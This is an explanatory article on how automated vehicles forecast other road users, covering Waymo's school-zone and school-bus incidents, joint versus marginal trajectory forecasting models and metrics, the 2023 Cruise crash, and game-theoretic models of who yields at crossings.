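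The following rough estimates are not from Waymo or the investigators. With the delay and braking assumed above, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 6 metres, so the girl probably came into view at about that distance. The car would have stopped in about another half a metre. With equal braking, a human who started to brake about 0.3 seconds after the car did would have hit her at 14 mph instead of 6. An average driver would be slower than that. FHWA's average driver needs 0.8 seconds longer than the automated car assumed here and would have hit her before braking. Waymo's claim about reaction time is therefore plausible.

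Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, disputes Waymo's choice of comparison. He told Axios, for *Robot vs. human* (2026), that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another route, and so avoided a panic stop. He also pointed out that older drivers have better safety records than young ones despite their slower reflexes. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman argues that companies' claims of unavoidable crashes are unconvincing when one considers how a careful and competent driver would respond to the setting. Waymo's statement does not call the crash unavoidable, but its comparison assumes the human driver would also be going 17 mph and considers only who would brake sooner.

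If the car had been travelling at 15 mph and had begun to react at the same point, it would have stopped before reaching her, whatever its delay or braking rate. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes more distance (17² − 6² = 253) than stopping from 15 mph (15² = 225). The slower human driver implied by Waymo's model could also have stopped from about 13 mph. Both speeds assume that she appeared at the same distance from the car. If she had run out a metre or two closer, 15 mph would also have been too fast.

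Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA who now heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including footage of what the girl was doing before she emerged. If the cameras had caught her getting out of the car or walking round it, the software would have had something to track. The NTSB has the footage, but its preliminary account does not cover when the Waymo's sensors first detected her.

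It is also unclear whether the car broke a speed limit. The NTSB places the collision in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph one, but does not give the car's speed in the slower zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* concluded that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier. That may be right, but the car could also have left the slower zone at 15 mph and, accelerating gently at about 1 m/s², reached 17 mph by the time the girl appeared.

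NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby, and how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools. The investigation therefore covers more than the speed limit, including whether the software should have expected a child it could not see. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March 2026.

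### Stopped school buses: a rule instead of a forecast

Children getting off a school bus may cross in front of it, where the bus hides them from passing traffic. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals, and to remain stopped, whether or not they can see a child. The rule has the same effect as a forecast that always includes a child hidden by the bus. Assuming the worst is practical here because the stops are short and the signals show drivers exactly when the rule applies.

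Waymo's cars broke this rule repeatedly. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and along its left side past the extended stop arm. In Austin, Texas, the school district listed 19 incidents in a letter asking Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. NHTSA asked the company whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo announced a recall but declined to suspend service.

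Waymo's explanation is in its recall filing of 10 December 2025, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the road. This prediction overrode the rule to stop for school buses, which is meant to make prediction unnecessary.

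The cars failed to stop, and stay stopped, as the law requires. The filing lists 12 related citations and no collisions. Waymo also noted that the sensors could still detect people while the cars passed a bus, but they cannot detect a child behind the bus until the child comes out. The update, which reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, stopped the software from prioritizing the need to clear the way over the need to wait.

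The incidents continued, and the Austin district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB described one with a different cause in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. It sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hit. The November update would not have prevented this, because the car waited correctly until the assistant gave it the wrong answer.

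On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier fix was adequate. Reuters reported, in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), that most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a small news site that read the regulator's filing. Outsiders cannot calculate an incident rate without that total and the distance the cars drove in each period. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the query, so incidents may have become less frequent even though most came after the fix. Waymo told reporters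 that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

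## Forecasting agents one by one or together

Crossing predictors and the constant-velocity formula forecast one road user at a time. But road users react to each other, so two forecasts that are reasonable separately can be impossible together.

Suppose two cars, A and B, reach a merge where only one of them can take the gap, and the automated car is following A. Each goes first half the time. A marginal forecast covers each agent separately, so it gives A a 0.5 probability of going and a 0.5 probability of waiting, and the same for B. To predict what the pair will do, the planner has to combine these numbers, most simply by multiplying them. A joint forecast directly gives a probability for each outcome of the pair.

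| Outcome | Marginal forecasts, multiplied | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes, B waits | 25% | 49% |
| B goes, A waits | 25% | 49% |
| Both go | 25% | 1% |
| Both wait | 25% | 1% |

Each car goes half the time in both columns, so the two forecasts are equally accurate for each car on its own. But the multiplied forecast gives a collision a probability of one quarter, and a planner that relied on it would brake for a crash at almost every merge. With the joint forecast, the planner can prepare for the two outcomes that really happen, and either follow A through the gap or leave room for B.

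The correct rule for combining the two is

p(A and B) = p(A) · p(B given A)

Multiplying marginal forecasts uses p(B) in place of p(B | A), which is right only if B's behaviour does not depend on A's. Here the chance that B goes if A goes is 0.02, so the chance that both go is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. More accurate marginal forecasts would not fix this, because they do not include the chance that B goes if A goes.

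### Scores for one agent and for the whole scene

A recording shows only one of the futures that could have happened. Researchers therefore let a model output several forecasts, often six, and score only the closest. For agent n and forecast k, the average and final errors are

ADE(n,k) = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖forecast position at time t − true position at time t‖

FDE(n,k) = ‖forecast position at time T − true position at time T‖

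where T is the last time step and ‖ ‖ means distance in metres. The marginal scores take the best forecast for each agent and then average over the N agents:

minADE = (1/N) · Σₙ minₖ ADE(n,k)

minFDE = (1/N) · Σₙ minₖ FDE(n,k)

The miss rate is the share of agents for whom none of the forecasts ends close enough to the true position. The scene-level versions swap the order, averaging over the agents within each forecast and then taking the best forecast:

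scene minADE = minₖ (1/N) · Σₙ ADE(n,k)

scene minFDE = minₖ (1/N) · Σₙ FDE(n,k)

A scene counts as a miss unless at least one forecast is close enough for every agent at once.

The merge shows why the order matters. Suppose a model makes two forecasts, "both go" and "both wait", but A goes and B waits. Suppose also that a car that does the opposite of its forecast is 10 metres from its forecast position on average. Marginal scoring uses A's path from the first forecast and B's from the second. Both are perfect, so minADE and the miss rate are 0. At scene level, each forecast is right about one car and wrong about the other, so minADE is 5 metres and the miss rate is 100 per cent. A second model that predicts "A goes, B waits" and "B goes, A waits" scores 0 on every measure. The two models get the same marginal scores, although the first predicted only a collision and a standstill.

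*Joint Metrics Matter* (Weng, Hoshino and colleagues, 2023) compared the marginal and scene-level errors of seven pedestrian forecasters. Each model made 20 forecasts of the next 4.8 seconds for people walking in five public places. Scene-level errors were about twice the marginal ones, and the ranking changed. MemoNet had the lowest average marginal error, 0.22 metres, but its scene-level error of 0.43 metres was higher than those of AgentFormer (0.38) and View Vertically (0.41).

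Part of this gap comes from how the errors are calculated, since the scene-level error can never be lower than the marginal one and grows with the number of people even if they don't interact. In the place with the fewest pedestrians, an average of 1.4 at a time, MemoNet's error rose from 0.41 metres (marginal) to 0.50 (scene-level). In the busiest, with about 26, it rose from 0.24 to 0.69, because a single forecast out of 20 had to be right about everybody. A doubled error is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores interaction.

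Predicted collisions are more direct evidence. In AgentFormer's forecasts, 6.3 per cent of pedestrians collided with somebody, compared with 0.5 per cent in the recordings. When Weng and colleagues retrained it with an added penalty for scene-level error, collisions fell to 5.3 per cent and scene-level error fell by 7 per cent, while the marginal error rose slightly. Some vehicle benchmarks now also count collisions between forecast agents, including INTERACTION, one of the two used in *ProgD* (2025).

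### Waymo's interaction task

*MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Waymo Open Motion Dataset holds about 103,000 recorded scenes of 20 seconds each, which yield 1.1 million shorter examples. One of the dataset's tasks is to forecast how a pair of interacting agents will move. Under the rules in Waymo's *Interaction Prediction*, a model receives one second of movement and a map, then makes up to six joint forecasts of the pair's next eight seconds, each with a confidence score.

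A forecast is close enough if the predicted positions of both agents are within set limits. At eight seconds, the predicted position of an agent that started faster than 11 m/s (25 mph) may be up to 3 metres off sideways and 6 metres off along its direction of travel. The limits are tighter at three and five seconds, and half as wide for agents that started at less than 1.4 m/s, about walking pace.

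The ranking depends on soft mAP, a version of mean average precision (mAP) that tests the confidence scores. It sorts a model's forecasts from most to least confident and gives a higher score when correct ones come first. In a simplified example with one pair of agents, a correct forecast in second place scores half of what it would in first. Soft mAP ignores extra forecasts that match the recording, which ordinary mAP penalises. A separate measure, the overlap rate, is the share of cases in which the most confident forecast shows either agent colliding with the other or with any other visible object.

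### Building a joint forecast

The method that takes the least computation combines the output of a marginal forecaster. If the forecaster predicts six paths for each agent, two agents make 36 pairs, and the software keeps the six best. According to Seff and colleagues, MTR (2022) gets the probability of each pair by multiplying the two marginal probabilities, as in the first column of the merge table. *TrajFlow* (2025), which generates varied paths for one agent at a time, also builds its pairs from marginal forecasts.

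JFP (2022) instead starts with a small set of paths predicted for each agent separately, then uses a trained network to score how well each pair of paths fits together. The probability that both cars go can therefore drop to almost zero even if each car is likely to go. But JFP can choose only among its starting paths. If B would slow slightly and pull in behind A, but none of B's starting paths shows this, JFP cannot predict it.

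M2I (2022) uses the rule p(A) · p(B given A) directly. As *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes it, the model labels one agent in a pair as the influencer and the other as the reactor. It forecasts the influencer alone, then the reactor given the influencer's predicted paths. In the merge, B would get one forecast for "A goes" and another for "A waits". The method depends on correct labels, and according to Seff and colleagues, these come from a hand-written rule. At a merge, both drivers may adjust to each other for several seconds, in which case neither label fits.

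Other models forecast whole scenes. *Scene Transformer* (Ngiam, Caine and colleagues, 2021) outputs a grid with a cell for every combination of future, agent and time step. Each cell holds a position, its uncertainty and a heading. The network alternates between attention across the time steps of a single agent and attention across all agents at a single time step, which takes less computation than linking everything at once.

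Whether these scenes are joint forecasts depends on a small change in training. In marginal training, researchers find the predicted future closest to what happened for each agent separately and correct the network only on that one. In joint training, they add up the errors of all agents in each future and correct only the future with the smallest total. The marginal and joint scores differ by the same swap in the order of minimum and average. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025) notes that joint training avoids computationally heavy processing afterwards but makes the network's task harder, because it has to predict how several agents will coordinate.

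When training corrects only the closest future, the others get little training and often end up as near-copies of each other, which wastes some of the six forecasts. To avoid this, *Parallel ModeSeq* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) puts the six scenes in order and gives each one information about the earlier ones, so it can cover a different future. If several scenes match the recording, training improves only the earliest and lowers the confidence of the rest, which pushes them towards other futures. Another layer passes information between the agents within each scene, and each scene gets a single confidence score.

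### One half-second at a time

MotionLM, which Seff and colleagues developed at Waymo, generates movement the way a language model generates text. Each of its 169 tokens combines one of 13 possible changes of movement along one axis with one of 13 along the other. The zero token means "keep moving as in the last step". Each token covers half a second of one agent's movement, so an eight-second forecast for two agents takes 32 tokens.

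At every step the model picks a token for each agent at the same moment, given everything that all agents have done so far:

p(all movements) = Πₜ Πₙ p(movement of agent n at step t, given all movements before t)

where Π means multiply. Within a single half-second the agents are independent, but at the next step each can react to what the other has just done. Seff and colleagues justify this with human reaction times, since drivers generally need at least half a second to lift off the accelerator when the car ahead brakes.

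At the merge, both cars might hold their speed in the first step. B's token in the second step depends on A having held its speed, so B may brake. In another run, A brakes first. The researchers run the model up to 512 times for each of up to eight trained copies, then group the results into six modes. If A goes first in 250 of 512 runs, that future has a probability of about 49 per cent. The model does not have to list the possible outcomes in advance.

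The researchers also isolated the effect of letting agents react to each other. In a marginal version of MotionLM, whose agents received no information about each other's movements during the forecast, the two agents overlapped in 4.0 per cent of predictions, compared with 2.9 per cent in the joint version. In one example, the marginal version predicted that a turning car would drive through a pedestrian. Scores generally improved the more often agents could exchange information, up to twice a second, the highest rate tested.

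### Scores on the interaction task

The table gives published test scores, averaged over forecasts of three, five and eight seconds. Waymo updated its metrics in 2024, so the older mAP scores are not directly comparable with the newer ones.

| Model | How it builds joint forecasts | Scene minADE | Scene minFDE | Miss rate | mAP, old rules | mAP, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene Transformer (2021) | Outputs whole scenes | 0.98 m | 2.19 m | 49% | 0.119 | |
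| M2I (2022) | One agent given the other | 1.35 m | 2.83 m | 55% | 0.124 | |
| MTR (2022) | Multiplies marginal forecasts | 0.92 m | 2.06 m | 44% | 0.204 | |
| JFP (2022) | Rescores pairs | 0.88 m | 1.99 m | 42% | 0.205 | |
| MotionLM (2023) | Step by step | 0.89 m | 2.01 m | 41% | 0.218 | |
| TrajFlow (2025) | Combines marginal forecasts | 0.94 m | 2.15 m | 42% | | 0.253 |
| IMPACT (2025) | Predicts intentions and paths together | 0.97 m | 2.27 m | 43% | | 0.266 |
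| Parallel ModeSeq (2025) | Outputs whole scenes | 0.77 m | 1.69 m | 38% | | 0.295 |

Parallel ModeSeq won Waymo's 2025 challenge. It led on every measure with a single model, while several competitors averaged the outputs of many. IMPACT (Sun, Yue and colleagues, 2025) came second. It predicts each agent's intention and which lines on the map the agent will occupy, and uses both to guide its forecast of the agent's path.

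There was no formal contest in 2026, according to Waymo's *Challenges*, but the leaderboards remain open. In May, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) published a leaderboard snapshot in *Mode-as-Sequence* that still had Parallel ModeSeq first, with a soft mAP of 0.298. Another model may have beaten it since.

The method of combining agents explains little of the ranking. MTR, which simply multiplies the agents' separate probabilities, beat both Scene Transformer and M2I on every measure. The scores seem to depend heavily on how accurate the individual paths are, and a strong marginal forecaster can make up for crude pairing. The models also differ in size, training and the number of copies combined, so the table cannot isolate the effect of joint forecasting. MotionLM's comparison of its own two versions is better evidence of that effect.

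For 38 per cent of pairs, none of the leading model's six forecasts was close enough for both agents. Waymo sorts each pair by the rarer type of agent in it, and Zhou and colleagues report a miss rate of 28 per cent for pairs of vehicles, 36 per cent for pairs that include a pedestrian but no cyclist, and 49 per cent for pairs with a cyclist. The most confident forecast overlapped with another object in 19 per cent of all cases, and in 29 per cent of those with a pedestrian. Some of these overlaps may involve third parties that the model did not have to forecast. All of these tests compare forecasts with recordings, so they do not show whether a better score makes a car safer.

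### What each extra agent costs

The interaction task has only two agents, and Waymo chooses them in advance. An automated car at a city junction may have a dozen people and vehicles around it and has to predict which of them will interact.

Marginal forecasts with K paths for each of N agents can be combined in Kᴺ ways. JFP avoids scoring every combination by scoring agents two at a time, and the number of pairs grows much more slowly. The length of MotionLM's forecast grows in proportion to the number of agents.

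| Agents | Combinations of six paths each | Pairs of agents to rescore | Tokens for eight seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 1 | 32 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 6 | 64 |
| 8 | 1,679,616 | 28 | 128 |

Some marginal forecasters begin with far more than six candidates. Zhou and colleagues cite 64 starting points per agent, which become 4,096 combinations for two agents, and argue that such methods cannot be extended to joint forecasting. The tokens seem to need less computation, but attention compares each token with the earlier ones, so four times as many tokens need about sixteen times as many comparisons.

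A model that forecasts whole scenes can output just six of them however many agents there are, but six cannot cover every possibility when three unrelated merges with two outcomes each make eight possible scenes. When agents do not affect each other, marginal forecasts, which treat each agent separately, lose no information and are much more compact. A sensible system would therefore group the agents that interact and forecast each group jointly.

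In practice, researchers cap the number of agents they forecast together. *VL-DPO* (2026) describes a MotionLM-style model that forecasts eight, the automated car and its seven nearest neighbours. Distance is only a rough guide to which agents matter, because a fast car 60 metres away can be more important than a parked one nearby. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) calls the full joint distribution over all agents and the whole forecast horizon computationally intractable. Its model works step by step, using one network to plan for the automated car and another to predict everyone else.

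These models are no longer too slow to use. Parallel ModeSeq takes about 48 milliseconds per scene, during which a car at 30 mph travels 0.6 metres. An earlier version that generated the modes one after another took 143 milliseconds. Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) found that larger models also do better, within a family of step-by-step models that forecast other agents and plan for the car. Up to a point, running a small model many times and grouping the results could match a larger model, but beyond that the larger model used less computation.

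### Forecasts that depend on the car's own plan

If the automated car is one of the two cars at the merge, the planner needs a separate forecast of the other driver for each of its candidate plans, as it did for the woman at the kerb. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* lists several models that take the plan as an extra input, and proposes a version that needs only a rough plan, such as a left turn, instead of an exact path. Scene Transformer learns by filling in hidden parts of a recording. To forecast what others will do under a given plan, Ngiam and colleagues leave visible the automated car's future path or only its destination.

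This method can treat a correlation as a cause. Seff and colleagues give the example of one car waiting behind another. In recordings, when the rear car moves off, the front car has almost always moved off first. A model that receives the rear car's entire future path at once can learn to predict that the front car drives away whenever the rear car drives forward. If the rear car is automated and its planner uses the model to check whether driving forward is safe, the model predicts that the front car will be gone. But the front car has no reason to move, and the automated car runs into it.

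MotionLM can avoid this error by revealing the plan one step at a time, so that the front car's predicted movement depends only on what the rear car has already done. The researchers tested both versions on pairs of agents from Waymo's dataset, using one agent's true path as the plan. Soft mAP for the other agent was 0.395 without a plan, 0.410 when the path was revealed step by step, and 0.427 when it was revealed all at once. Revealing the whole path scored best, even though it could lead to a rear-end collision, because the benchmark measures how well forecasts match what happened, and one agent's later movements can be a clue to what the other did earlier to cause them.

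Revealing the plan step by step removes only some of these false links. Seff and colleagues acknowledge that recordings cannot establish cause and effect, since both drivers may have responded to something the data do not include. Crossing predictors that learn from the recording driver's braking have the same problem. Models that explain yielding by each person's payoffs are meant to avoid it by specifying why somebody would give way.

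A forecast that depends on the car's plan can also make a planner too aggressive. In one of the paper's examples, the model predicted that a pedestrian considered alone would most likely cross the road. When the model was also given the path of a turning car, it predicted that the pedestrian would wait. That may well be right, but a planner that always relied on such predictions would turn in front of people on the assumption that they would stop.

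### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

That evening in San Francisco, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman whom another car had just knocked into its path. She was severely injured but survived. Cruise commissioned an investigation, published in January 2024. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's conduct, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two parts into a single timeline.

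The Cruise car, with no passengers, was waiting at a red light in the kerb lane, with a human-driven Nissan on its left. After the light turned green, the woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds before the Cruise car hit her | What happened | Cruise car's speed |
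|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| 7.7 | The software forecasts that she will cross the car's lane; the car keeps accelerating | |
| 5.3 | She leaves the car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| 4.8 | The forecast paths of the woman and the Nissan conflict | |
| 4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | |
| 2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking first | 17.6 mph |
| 2.0 | The software loses her track and recovers it only now and then | |
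| 0.78 | She enters the car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead | 18.4 mph |
| 0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her | 18.6 mph |

The car stopped on top of her, misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise did not volunteer the dragging to California's vehicle regulator, which suspended the company's permits on 24 October. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November.

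Exponent found that at 4.8 seconds the forecast paths for the Nissan and the woman were "consistent with a potential collision", but the ADS did not consider that the two might collide. Exponent identified no hardware or software fault, but it listed the automated car's failure to anticipate that she might come back into its lane as a contributing factor. It concluded that the automated car would have avoided her completely if it had braked when she entered its lane, even allowing for the delay before the brakes act.

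A rough calculation, not taken from Exponent or Koopman, suggests that this last conclusion is right but leaves little margin. To stop within 6.6 metres from 18.4 mph, a car with a 0.2-second delay has to brake at about 7 m/s², close to an ordinary car's limit. With the same braking and the 0.3-second delay assumed earlier for automated cars, it would still have hit her at about 7 mph. Stopping in response to the first collision would have been far easier, because the Cruise car was about 23 metres from where it later hit her when the Nissan struck her, and a controlled stop at 3.4 m/s² would have taken about 12 metres.

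Koopman uses the same facts to criticise the car's whole approach to the junction. The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane, because it had correctly forecast that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down or otherwise take care when someone is in a crosswalk, and the extra speed left the car less time to react to surprises. Koopman counts three warnings that the software did not act on: a pedestrian stranded in a traffic lane, a car hitting her, and that car braking hard. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he adds that the software could not recognise that a pedestrian in the next lane was about to be hit.

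Koopman also objects to the standards Exponent used to judge the car. In his reading, Exponent treats the car as a highly skilled robot when explaining why it accelerated, but as a human driver when explaining why it could not have reacted in time. Quinn Emanuel quotes Cruise staff calling the idea that the car should have tracked the pedestrian through such a collision an "insane hypothetical". Koopman answers that it happened, and that driverless cars will meet other events their designers thought unreasonable. Exponent's part is heavily redacted in places, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both parts show Cruise in the best possible light.

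A joint forecaster might not have prevented the crash. The published accounts do not establish whether Cruise's software forecast agents separately or together, but the paths it predicted already showed the conflict. The software lacked a step that checked other agents' paths against each other and worked out where a collision would send them. A joint model could even have hidden the danger, because models like MotionLM learn from ordinary traffic, where drivers almost always brake for someone in front of them, and researchers count overlapping paths as errors. Such a model would probably have predicted that the Nissan would stop.

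The 1 per cent in the merge table is therefore worth keeping. A planner should not brake hard for so small a chance, but it can respond in proportion. The Cruise car was doing about 14 mph when the two paths first conflicted, and holding that speed instead of accelerating would have delayed it by about a second.

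## Who yields: behaviour at crossings, merges and turns, and game-theoretic models of it

Forecasters such as MotionLM learn from recordings who usually goes first, but they don't model why people give way. A planner needs such a model to evaluate a move that is rare in the recordings, such as edging into a gap that most human drivers would leave. Game-theoretic models try to explain yielding by treating an encounter as a game in which each person weighs delay against the risk of a collision and allows for what the other is likely to do. Real road users decide who goes first partly in this way and partly by simpler means.

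### What people go by

A pedestrian waiting at a road without a crossing decides whether to go mostly by how many seconds remain before the next car arrives. That time was the main factor in the experiments behind *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024), but speed also mattered. With the same number of seconds to spare, people were more likely to step out in front of a faster car.

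Tian, Markkula and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic*, explain this by what the eye sees. An approaching car fills a growing angle of the pedestrian's view, and the rate of growth is

θ̇ = w·v / (Z² + w²/4)

where w is the car's width, v its speed and Z its distance. A car 1.95 metres wide and four seconds away grows by about 0.84 degrees per second at 30 km/h, but by only 0.42 at 60 km/h, because it is twice as far off. The faster car looks half as threatening, yet it needs about 1.5 seconds' worth of travel for an emergency stop, compared with 0.9 for the slower one. A forecaster that used only the time to arrival would therefore underestimate how often people step out in front of fast cars.

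Pedestrians crossing a stream of traffic also compare gaps. In Tian and colleagues' model, a pedestrian is less likely to take a gap that looks no better than one they have already refused, or that has a safer-looking gap behind it. Adding these comparisons significantly improved the model's fit to data from an immersive pedestrian simulator.

Evidence conflicts on whether pedestrians accept shorter gaps the longer they wait. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) lists this growing impatience among the established findings. Tian and colleagues cite studies in which the pedestrians who waited were more cautious, and a meta-study that found too little evidence for a linear relationship. Both patterns could be real. Cautious people wait longer, so comparing different people can hide each person's growing impatience. A planner that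 raised its risk estimate for every second a pedestrian waited at the kerb would be relying on an unsettled result.

A car signals that it will yield mainly by slowing down. According to Wang, Ebel and colleagues' review, people start to cross earlier when a yielding car approaches slowly and when it stops farther from the crossing. Most pedestrians wait for this signal before crossing. *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival of fully automated vehicles* cites observations at a zebra crossing without lights, where 46 per cent of pedestrians waited until the cars had stopped, 18 per cent waited until they had slowed, and 2 per cent walked out without waiting for any reaction. In the remaining 34 per cent, the cars did not give way.

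Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, summarise a driving-simulator study in which an automated car slowed briefly to signal its intentions. This had no effect on which gaps drivers accepted when overtaking, perhaps because they could not perceive it. The editorial also describes a linked simulator in which one person drove and another walked. Drivers who were not going to yield moved sideways away from the pedestrian, while those who were going to yield moved closer, so a forecaster can use sideways movement as well as speed to predict yielding.

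Horns, lights and gestures play a small part in settling who goes first. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, watched 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at six sites in Leeds, Munich and Athens, all on roads with a speed limit of about 50 km/h. Fewer than 1 per cent of drivers sounded the horn or flashed their lights, and about 4 per cent of drivers and about 6 per cent of pedestrians made a hand gesture. At the one zebra crossing, 73 per cent of cars slowed for the pedestrian and 55 per cent stopped. At the other five sites, where drivers had priority, the share that slowed ranged from 0 to 30 per cent.

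Gestures may matter more where nobody clearly has priority. In *Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area*, Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues (2025) studied recordings of drivers yielding to pedestrians and found that gestures were more common in ambiguous situations than in regulated ones. Drivers used them to settle who should go, and pedestrians used them mostly to say thank you. Lee and colleagues also expect more explicit communication at low speeds and in deadlocks, which their sites did not include.

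Studies differ on how many pedestrians say they use eye contact. Only 27 per cent of those Lee and colleagues questioned just after crossing reported using it, but in AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues' *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019), 66 per cent of 357 people said they usually seek it. The researchers then showed them photographs of a car at distances of 5 to 30 metres in nine kinds of light. At 15 metres, 91 per cent of answers were that the viewer could not tell where the driver was looking. When people did choose one of the two other options, they were right only 60 per cent of the time. A car at 25 mph covers 15 metres in 1.3 seconds, and most pedestrians have decided whether to cross before it is that close. Judging from photographs on a screen is harder than judging on a street, where people can move their heads, but 91 per cent is a large majority.

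More than 90 per cent of pedestrians show some form of attention before they cross, mostly by looking towards the traffic, according to *Agreeing to Cross* (2017). Looking lets them see how the car is moving even if they don't see the driver's face. It may also influence the driver. AlAdawy and colleagues cite a field experiment in which more drivers stopped for pedestrians who looked them in the eye than for those who looked over their heads. Pedestrians can't make eye contact with an automated car, but its cameras can detect which way they are facing.

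At merges, too, movement matters more than signals. Lee and Domeyer report on a study in which German motorway drivers described lane changes aloud. Movement made up 42 per cent of the cues, the surrounding traffic 45 per cent, and explicit signals such as indicators 13 per cent. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023), pairs of volunteers drove towards the same merge. The cars' initial positions and speeds largely explained who went first.

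### The game of chicken

In this example, a pedestrian and a car approach the same spot, and each can go or yield. Whoever yields loses 2 points for the delay, and each loses 100 in a collision. The numbers are invented, and setting the collision losses equal makes the pedestrian's position look better than it is. Each cell lists the pedestrian's payoff first.

| | Car goes | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
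| **Pedestrian goes** | −100, −100 | 0, −2 |
| **Pedestrian yields** | −2, 0 | −2, −2 |

Game theorists call this chicken. An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither player would want to change alone, and here there are two: the car goes and the pedestrian yields, or the reverse. In a third equilibrium both players choose at random. A player is indifferent between going and yielding when the other goes with probability p such that

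100·p = 2

so p is 0.02. Both then go in 0.02 × 0.02 of encounters, or one in 2,500.

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) extends the game over time. Two players approach a crossing point along rows of squares. At each turn, each player moves one or two squares without knowing the other's choice, and the researchers solve the game backwards from the collision. Yielding becomes more likely as the players get close, because earlier on there is still time for the other to give way. When position is the only signal, the best strategies always include some chance of a collision, because without it neither player would have a reason to yield.

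If pedestrians know that a cautious automated car always yields, the left column of the table no longer applies. They lose nothing by going and 2 by waiting, so they will always go and the car will always wait. Camara and colleagues made this argument in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, also from 2018, and estimated people's payoffs from an experiment in a plus-shaped maze. The planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball made a similar argument that year in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*.

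In the invented game, a 2 per cent chance that the car will not stop is enough to make waiting as good as going. With human drivers that risk exists because some are distracted, impatient or drunk, but it would be wrong for a company to program it into a car. Camara and Fox have since studied a milder deterrent, the discomfort people feel when a car comes close.

To take advantage of a car that always yields, pedestrians have to leave it room to stop and recognise that it is automated. At 30 mph, anyone who steps out less than about 17 metres ahead of it still risks being hit. Lee and Domeyer describe studies in which a hidden driver made an ordinary car look driverless. Only 30 per cent of cyclists in one study noticed the empty seat unprompted. People reacted much as usual when the car moved in a familiar way. Those were single encounters with disguised cars, but residents who pass the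 same conspicuous robotaxis every day for a year have far more opportunity to learn what they can get away with.

### Leaders and followers

A planner can also solve the game as a sequence in which the automated car leads and the person follows. Sadigh and colleagues did this in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, published in 2016. For each plan the car might adopt, the software works out the person's best reply, using a reward function learned from human driving. It then picks the plan whose predicted reply suits the car best. With x for the car's plan and y for the person's,

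y*(x) = the y that maximises R_person(x, y)

and the car chooses the x that maximises R_car(x, y*(x)).

The car can then plan to influence people as well as avoid them. In simulations, it merged in front of a driver because it predicted that the driver would brake. At a junction where its goal was to let the other driver go first, it edged backwards.

The method assumes that the follower knows the leader's plan and will respond sensibly, so its predictions fail when the other driver is looking at a phone or also expects to lead. It also plans only a short way ahead, because it must solve a second optimisation problem for each candidate plan.

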